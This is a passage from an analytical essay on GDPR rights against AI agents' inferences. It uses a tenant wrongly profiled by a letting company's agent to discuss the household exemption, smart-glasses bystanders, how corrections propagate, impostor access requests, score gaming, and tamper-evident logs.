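It is easiest to tell who has to answer when a company selects the services in advance. The AEPD notes that an agent might accept terms or give consent on somebody's behalf, for instance to read a news site, and so create a relationship that nobody at the company intended. If the letting company's agent entered Ana's name on such a site, the site might not appear in the company's documentation. The AEPD suggests limiting agents to a list of approved services, which would also make Ana's request much easier to answer.

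### When the agent belongs to a friend

The Spanish guidance does not cover agents that people use at home. Suppose Ana asks her friend Ben to lend her money for a deposit, and Ben has his AI assistant look into her. It searches the web, reads her old emails to him and concludes that her income is unstable.

The GDPR does not apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Ben is probably exempt, so Ana has no right to make him show her the conclusion or correct it. The AI Act would not help her either, because its definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

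The Court of Justice interprets the household exemption narrowly. The exemption did not cover a church volunteer who wrote about her colleagues on a public web page (*Lindqvist*, C-101/01) or a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, C-212/13). Ben would lose it if he posted his assistant's conclusion publicly, or if he were assessing Ana for a job at his firm. It is less clear whether he would keep it if he wanted to hire her as a nanny. The purpose is domestic, but Ana could lose a job over it, and a narrow interpretation should favour her.

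The exemption protects Ben, but not the company behind his assistant. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) notes that the GDPR still applies to firms that provide the means for household activities. For example, a firm may be a controller when its AI answers a wearer's question by analysing a camera image that includes other people. By the same reasoning, the provider of Ben's assistant could be a controller for the assistant's conclusion about Ana.

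The provider might reply that it only follows Ben's instructions and is therefore a processor. Because Ben is exempt, Ana would then have no controller to ask. Even if the provider accepted that it is a controller, it would have to search Ben's private conversations to answer her, and his privacy could limit what it disclosed.

The exemption rightly lets people form private opinions of their friends, but the law was written when doing so rarely involved compiling a file. Chen and colleagues' agent could profile someone for less than $3, so the exemption now covers investigations that few people would once have paid for.

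### A bystander who does not know whom to ask

A woman in smart glasses sits opposite a man on a tram and asks the built-in assistant about him. He may not notice the glasses. According to the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *G7 DPAs compendium of approaches on smart glasses* (2026), manufacturers now design them to look like ordinary ones.

PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) reports that Hamburg's data protection authority took apart a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The warning light was practically invisible outdoors. On the second generation, it did not come on when the wearer only talked to the assistant about their surroundings.

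In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about body cameras on Swedish public transport that people must get the essential information at the moment of filming. The Court treated filming as collecting data directly from the person, so Article 13 of the GDPR applies rather than Article 14, which allows up to a month to inform them. Article 14 would apply to anything the assistant then found about the man online. It makes an exception when informing the person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and a company that does not know who he is would probably rely on that. The company would still have to protect his interests, for instance by publishing the information.

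The man also has to work out who the controller is. The Hamburg authority considers the wearer a controller in most everyday situations outside the home. In a statement adopted a month later, the EDPB exempts some private uses, such as personal translation, but says makers and AI providers who are controllers should not rely on wearers to inform bystanders.

If the wearer has left Meta's AI training on, which is the default, the Hamburg authority considers that the household exemption no longer applies and that the wearer and Meta are joint controllers for the training data. This would help the man considerably, because he could go straight to Meta about those data. Otherwise he might have to find the wearer, a stranger who got off at the next stop. The privacy group noyb says in *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* that rights are hard to enforce when nobody knows who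 owns the device.

Meta might still reply that it cannot tell which recordings show him. Under Article 11, a controller does not have to collect extra data to identify someone. If it can show that it cannot identify him, his rights of access, correction and erasure do not apply unless he provides information that lets it do so. The tram line and the time might be enough, if the company can search its recordings that way. A photo of his face might work better, but the company would have to use facial recognition to search for a match, which may be what he objects to.

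The Article 11 defence becomes weaker as a device gets better at recognising people. The Hamburg investigators found that Meta's app had database tables for grouping faces, but they were empty. In June 2026, other researchers reported that the software could be made to identify people the glasses had previously encountered, and Meta then changed the software.

The app also kept a log of what the assistant said to the wearer, so a conclusion about the man could remain as text in an account he cannot open. Meta lets third parties object to AI training, but the Hamburg authority found that this process is more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out and does not apply retroactively.

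*EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that five member states, including France and Germany, want a common EU approach to smart glasses, partly because of gaps in the protection of bystanders. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen has expressed confidence in the existing rules. The Hamburg findings suggest that those rules bind the right companies, but that bystanders have hardly any way to use them.

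### Passing on a correction

When a controller corrects, erases or restricts data, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also tell the person who the recipients are if they ask. Suppose the letting company sent "income unstable" to a tenant-screening database, which passed it on to two landlords. A correction should then travel as follows:

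1. The letting company removes the redundancy from Ana's file, finds every conclusion that came from it, and withdraws or recalculates the score.
2. It tells the database what was wrong and what replaces it.
3. The database corrects its own entry and tells the two landlords.
4. Any landlord who refused Ana because of the entry reconsiders her application.

Article 19 of the GDPR covers the notices in steps 2 and 3. It does not oblige a recipient to correct anything, though the accuracy principle should. It also doesn't require anyone to carry out step 4. If the letting company deleted the redundancy from its records but defended its score as an opinion, it might send the database no notice about the score.

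Corrections under Article 19 also go only to those who received the data from the company. The broker that sold the company the false report is a source, not a recipient, so it could keep selling the report until Ana complained to it separately.

Even within one organisation, a simple instruction can fail to reach the right system. Europrivacy reports that in July 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined the bank BBVA about €5.5 million after a customer opted out of marketing in its app but received at least ten more messages over seven months. The bank had recorded his choice correctly, but a technical fault kept it from reaching the system that sent the messages. A corrected inference may have to reach several companies and the memories of their agents. The ICO warns that one false item in an agent's memory can affect many decisions.

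Under Navaie's scheme for deletions, the person gets a confirmation only after every service further down the chain has sent its own. Deletion from backups could wait, provided the company deletes the item again whenever it restores a backup. The same procedure would suit corrections. Ana would at least know that the process was unfinished if no confirmation arrived.

### Identifiers for agents and decisions

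*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up information about the system, such as whom to contact. If the letting company's agent had shown the broker an identifier, the broker could have recorded which agent bought the report, and Ana could have traced the sale to the letting company.

This would require someone to keep a reliable register. Companies may create an agent for one task and shut it down minutes later, so the identifier is useful only if the register still shows who ran the agent. The AEPD warns that accounts for agents and other software are growing in number and are already hard to monitor and revoke. Even with a reliable register, an identifier would lead Ana only to the agent, not to what it concluded about her.

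A reference number on each decision would probably help Ana more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* comes closest to proposing this, with a chain of records that links the source data to the decision and its effects. If the letting company put a number on Ana's refusal, and the vendor, the model developer and the broker stored it with their parts of the record, she could quote it to each of them. They could then find the right records without searching for her name, which caused the original problem. Any correction could be filed under the same number.

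The scheme would fail wherever a firm did not pass the number on, and the GDPR does not require such a number. It would also not help the man on the tram, because he never receives a decision. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, has suggested that smart glasses could alert people nearby through privacy-friendly notifications on their phones. If the notification included a contact address and a reference number for the recording, the man could request the recording without sending anyone a photo of his face.

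## What are the risks of opening the record, and how can they be limited?

If Ana can use a reference number to find every firm's part of her record, an impostor could use it too. The full record would include her bank statement, a web page about another woman, and whatever else the agent read. Opponents of broad access also worry that companies would have to keep detailed files on everyone they assess, and that applicants would use what they learn to cheat. There is strong evidence for the risk from impostors, but much weaker evidence for the risk of cheating.

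### How much must the company keep?

The GDPR lets a company keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. *GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019), a paper on fraudulent access requests, quotes a recital under which controllers should not retain personal data just to be able to answer possible requests. The letting company therefore needs another reason to keep Ana's trace, and it has at least two. It must be able to show that it used her data lawfully, and it may have to defend the refusal.

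An older ruling suggests how long these reasons last. In *Rijkeboer* (C-553/07), a Dutch man asked the city of Rotterdam who it had given his data to in the previous two years. The city deleted its list of recipients after one year but kept the data itself for much longer. The Court of Justice held in 2009 that this was not a fair balance unless keeping the list longer would be an excessive burden. By the same logic, if the company keeps "income unstable" in Ana's file, it should also keep the record of where that conclusion came from.

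The organization doesn't need a second copy of everything. Its instructions to the agent, the model version and the cut-off are the same for every applicant, so it can store them once. For some other items, it can keep a pointer to an existing copy, or a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file.

| Part of Ana's record | What to keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her form (D1) and the lease note (D4) | A pointer to the copy on file | The company already has them |
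| Her bank statement (D2) | The two deposits, and a hash of the statement | Ana has the original, and the hash can confirm that it is the same file |
| The redundancy page (D3) | A full copy, the address, and the search that found it | The page may change or disappear |
| Pages the agent opened but left out of the assessment | The addresses and times | They show what it looked for |
| The inference, the score and the steps between | Everything | No other copy exists |

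A hash cannot recreate a lost file, and it matches only an identical one. If Ana downloaded her statement again, a new date hidden in the file could change the hash. Hashing is also a poor way to hide short items. If the company stored only a hash of her monthly salary, anyone with that hash could test every whole-euro amount from 1,000 to 10,000 against it in less than a second. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret.

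The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping the trace. A sensible period would last until Ana could no longer bring a claim about the refusal, or until any dispute ended. The company would then delete both the trace and the conclusion. But she can use that time only if the company tells her that the trace exists.

Navaie recommends removing unnecessary data before it reaches the log. In one example, a travel agent's software removes a passport number before contacting a hotel, because the hotel needs only the city, dates and room type. This points to the best reply to the objection about detailed files, which is that most of what is in a trace is there because the agent collected it. If the company is uncomfortable storing forty pages about Ana, it should ask why its agent read them. It should also keep the agent from reading old traces, or they will become another source for its conclusions.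 Wang and colleagues list auditing that protects privacy among the unsolved research problems.

### Other people in the file

Suppose the agent also read an email in which a former landlord told the company that Ana paid her rent late. Ana needs to know about the accusation to answer it, but the landlord may have expected the email to stay private.

The usual solution is redaction, which means blacking out whatever identifies the other person. It often fails when the reader knows the people involved. If Ana has had only two landlords, she can work out who wrote the email from "she paid late in 2023". The company could remove the year too, but then she would not know which payments to check to prove the landlord wrong. The more an accusation depends on one person's word, the harder it is to hide that person's identity and still give Ana a fair chance to reply.

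Redacting D3 would be even less useful. It would hide the age, employer or photograph that shows the other woman is not Ana, and the page is public anyway.

The European Court of Human Rights considered confidential informants in *Gaskin v United Kingdom* (1989). Graham Gaskin had grown up in care and wanted to see his file, but Liverpool's council would release documents only if the people who wrote them agreed, and only 19 of the 46 contributors did. The court accepted that confidentiality mattered, but found that the UK had violated Gaskin's rights because no independent authority could decide whether to release a document when its contributor refused or did not answer. A company that receives tips about tenants has the same conflict of interest as the council, so it should not make the final decision either.

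An organisation answering an access request may also disclose data about someone else with a similar or identical name. *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"* (Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues, 2019) reports that some organisations did this. If the woman on the redundancy page sent the letting company an access request, the company might send her Ana's bank statement.

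### Requests from impostors

Di Martino and colleagues posed as two of their co-authors and asked 55 organisations for the co-authors' data, using public information, edited copies of identity cards and persuasion. Fifteen organisations handed over personal data, including financial transactions and location histories. None of the 14 organisations that required an account login to release data gave any to the impostors.

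Pavur and Knerr used a weaker attack on about 150 organisations. Pavur posed as Knerr, with her consent, and requested her data, knowing little more than her name, email addresses and phone numbers. About a quarter of the organisations that had data on her released sensitive information without checking who was asking. Another 15% asked for proof of identity that, in the researchers' view, an impostor could easily steal or forge. A British rail company asked for a copy of her passport but accepted a postmarked envelope instead. A security firm she had never heard of sent some of her old passwords, which still worked on at least ten accounts, including one at a bank.

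The largest experiment, *GDPR*, covered 326 controllers and found that 8.9% would disclose data to anyone who asked. The lower rate is not evidence that practice had improved, because the organisations and methods differed. The experiment also found that controllers who asked for identity documents had no proper tools for detecting an altered copy.

Warnings seem to have helped little. In *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies* (Di Martino, Meers and colleagues, 2022), researchers retested 40 of the organisations from the 2019 experiment, having told the vulnerable ones how to fix the problem. Seventeen gave data to an impostor, compared with 15 the first time, and eight failed both tests. One organisation revealed the exact routes a person had taken over more than three years. The second test used registered letters instead of emails and took place during the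 pandemic, so the totals are not strictly comparable.

These experiments measure how often fraud would succeed, not how often people attempt it. The 2022 researchers interviewed three data protection officers, and one reported that someone going through a divorce had used access requests to seek a former partner's data. A former partner might know Ana's date of birth and old addresses, and a fuller trace would reveal more to them. The rule against abusive requests would not stop a good impostor, whose request would look ordinary.

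### Checking identity without collecting more data

Stricter checks can prevent people from using their right of access. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one researcher sent access requests to 454 data brokers registered in California. Of these, 195 never replied, and only 22 supplied any data about the researcher. Forty-five asked for sensitive proof, such as a social security number, an identity document or a selfie. Only two of the six brokers that received the full social security number answered the request. Most brokers that replied had no data on the researcher, so the requests gave personal information to firms that had none before.

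California requires a business to match at least three reliable details and get a signed declaration before it reveals specific data. If a broker had merged Ana's record with the other woman's, her correct address might not match, and the broker could refuse to show her the mistake she wanted to correct. *Let My Data Go* (2026) reports that some brokers also make intrusive checks when people only ask them to stop selling their data, even though California law forbids such checks.

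Cormack (2022) points out in *Comments on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* that secure identification can be impossible when an organisation has had no previous contact with the person. Lauradoux and Santos (2022) criticise European regulators in *Feedbacks on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* for giving inconsistent advice and for requesting unnecessary documents themselves.

The problem is much easier for the letting company. Di Martino and colleagues recommend that an organisation first use an existing account login. If that isn't possible, it should send a code to an email address it already has or call a known phone number. If none of these is possible, it should ask for details that an outsider would not know. The letting company could send a code to the email address on Ana's application and would not need her passport. Hansen and Büttner (2024) report in *Secure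 and Privacy-Preserving Authentication for Data Subject Rights Enforcement* that a Dutch media company switched to email checks after a fine in 2022 for demanding full identity documents.

Hansen and Büttner propose using electronic identity for requests where no account exists. Ana's phone would confirm only the details needed, such as her name and date of birth, with a government's guarantee that they are correct. The EU's planned digital identity wallet could do this. According to *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), the wallet should reject requests for details that an organisation has not registered to ask for. An organisation might still register to ask for more than it needs, and there is no plan for the wallet to show a website's reason for asking.

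The wallet is also late. The deadline is 24 December 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 member states would miss it. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official who says that practically no country will be ready. Even a working wallet will not stop every impostor, because it relies on states to issue honest credentials. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) considers a state that forges identity documents to obtain dissidents' data.

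### Gaming the score

In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Moritz Hardt and colleagues model gaming by assuming that a person who knows the rule changes their data if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort and expense of the change. If Ana knew that irregular deposits raised her score, she could have her aunt's gift paid into another account with almost no effort or expense. A company that expects this can set a stricter cut-off, but honest applicants then have to meet it too.

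Colombia's government used a poverty score to allocate benefits, and there is evidence that the score was gamed. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), found that households suddenly clustered just on the eligible side of the cut-off when local officials received the formula. This is good evidence against publishing a whole formula with its cut-off. It is weaker evidence against showing people their own files, since the cheating apparently involved officials with some control over the scores.

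To address this risk, the company could withhold the exact weights but still show Ana its data and reasons. Knowing about D3 would hardly help a dishonest applicant, who cannot easily change a stranger's redundancy. If an applicant responds to an explanation by paying off a debt, the lower score may be deserved.

### Copying the model

The theory of model copying is straightforward for simple scores. Suppose a score *p* follows this formula, where the *x* values are an applicant's data and the *w* values are the weights:

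log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

There are *n* weights and one constant, *b*, so *n* + 1 exact scores for suitably different inputs are enough to calculate them all. A model with 20 inputs would need 21 scores. Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) to make near-perfect copies of models hosted by Amazon. Explanations can make copying faster. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019) that a single explanation reveals every weight of a linear model if it states how strongly each input affects the output.

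Unlike those researchers, rejected tenants cannot choose their inputs, and they might see only rounded scores. An agent that reads web pages also has no fixed list of inputs to solve for. In 2018, the German campaign OpenSCHUFA collected more than 2,000 credit reports that people had requested from SCHUFA. The reports revealed some odd ratings but not the formula. OpenAI's 2025 complaint that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had copied from its models concerned the models' ordinary output, not explanations to people affected by decisions. A limit on repeated test questions would deal with most of the remaining risk.

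### Letting someone else inspect the record

If the company has a good reason not to show Ana something, someone she can trust might look at it for her. Courts and data protection authorities can already do this, including under the trade-secret procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Some authorities, such as the CNIL in France, check police or intelligence files for people who aren't allowed to see them.

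But the person may learn almost nothing under this arrangement. A Belgian man was refused a security clearance because he had attended demonstrations. He asked the police supervisory body to check his data, and it told him only that it had made the necessary checks. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in his case (C-333/22) that people must be able to challenge such an answer in court. An inspector of Ana's file would need to tell her at least whether the company had used information about someone else, because only she can say which facts are hers.

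One file rarely reveals a pattern, but unions and associations can help by comparing many. Worker Info Exchange, a British organisation, makes access requests for drivers and compares the results. A tenants' association could do the same and discover that the agent often confuses people who share a name. It would need each tenant's permission and good security, since the pooled files would attract thieves.

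Hansen and Büttner suggest that other intermediaries could save people from proving their identity repeatedly. Data intermediaries, a type of organisation regulated by EU law, would check identities for many controllers, but this remains a proposal. California already lets residents send one deletion request to all registered brokers, though the service does not show them what the brokers hold. Van Kempen and colleagues note that California will also require regular independent audits of brokers from 2028. Audits could catch firms that ignore requests, but would not normally settle whether one person's record is right.

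### Proving that the record is unaltered

Linking each log entry to the one before makes a single alteration visible, but the company could rewrite the whole log. To prevent that, it has to give a fingerprint of the log to an outsider before any dispute begins. A structure called a Merkle tree lets it do so without revealing anyone's data:

1. At the end of the day, the company adds a random value to each applicant's trace and computes a hash of the result.
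2. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains.
3. It sends that last hash to an outside body, such as a regulator or a tenants' association.
4. If Ana asks for her trace, the company sends it with its random value and the other hashes she needs to recompute the last one.

With 1,024 applicants, she needs only ten other hashes to check her trace. If her result matches the one the outsider holds, nobody has changed her trace since that day. The check tells her nothing about the other 1,023 applicants. The company can later delete the traces and random values and keep the hashes, so it can still comply with a limit on storage.

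Browsers already rely on this technique. In a system called Certificate Transparency, public logs built as Merkle trees record the certificates that identify websites, so outsiders can spot false ones. Wang and colleagues found almost nothing similar for AI agents.

Proving that a trace is complete is harder. Numbering the entries shows if one is later deleted, but not if the software never logged a search. The company could send all the agent's traffic through a gateway that records each request before sending it on, ideally one that another firm runs. Ana would then have to trust that firm, and trust that the agent had no other route to the web.

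Zero-knowledge proofs could let a company show that a particular model produced a score from particular inputs, without revealing the model. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That may be practical for a disputed refusal, though not for every step of every assessment. Such a proof would expose a company that swapped models or hid an input after the fact, but not the mistake about Ana, because the agent did calculate 0.70 from a file that contained another woman's redundancy.
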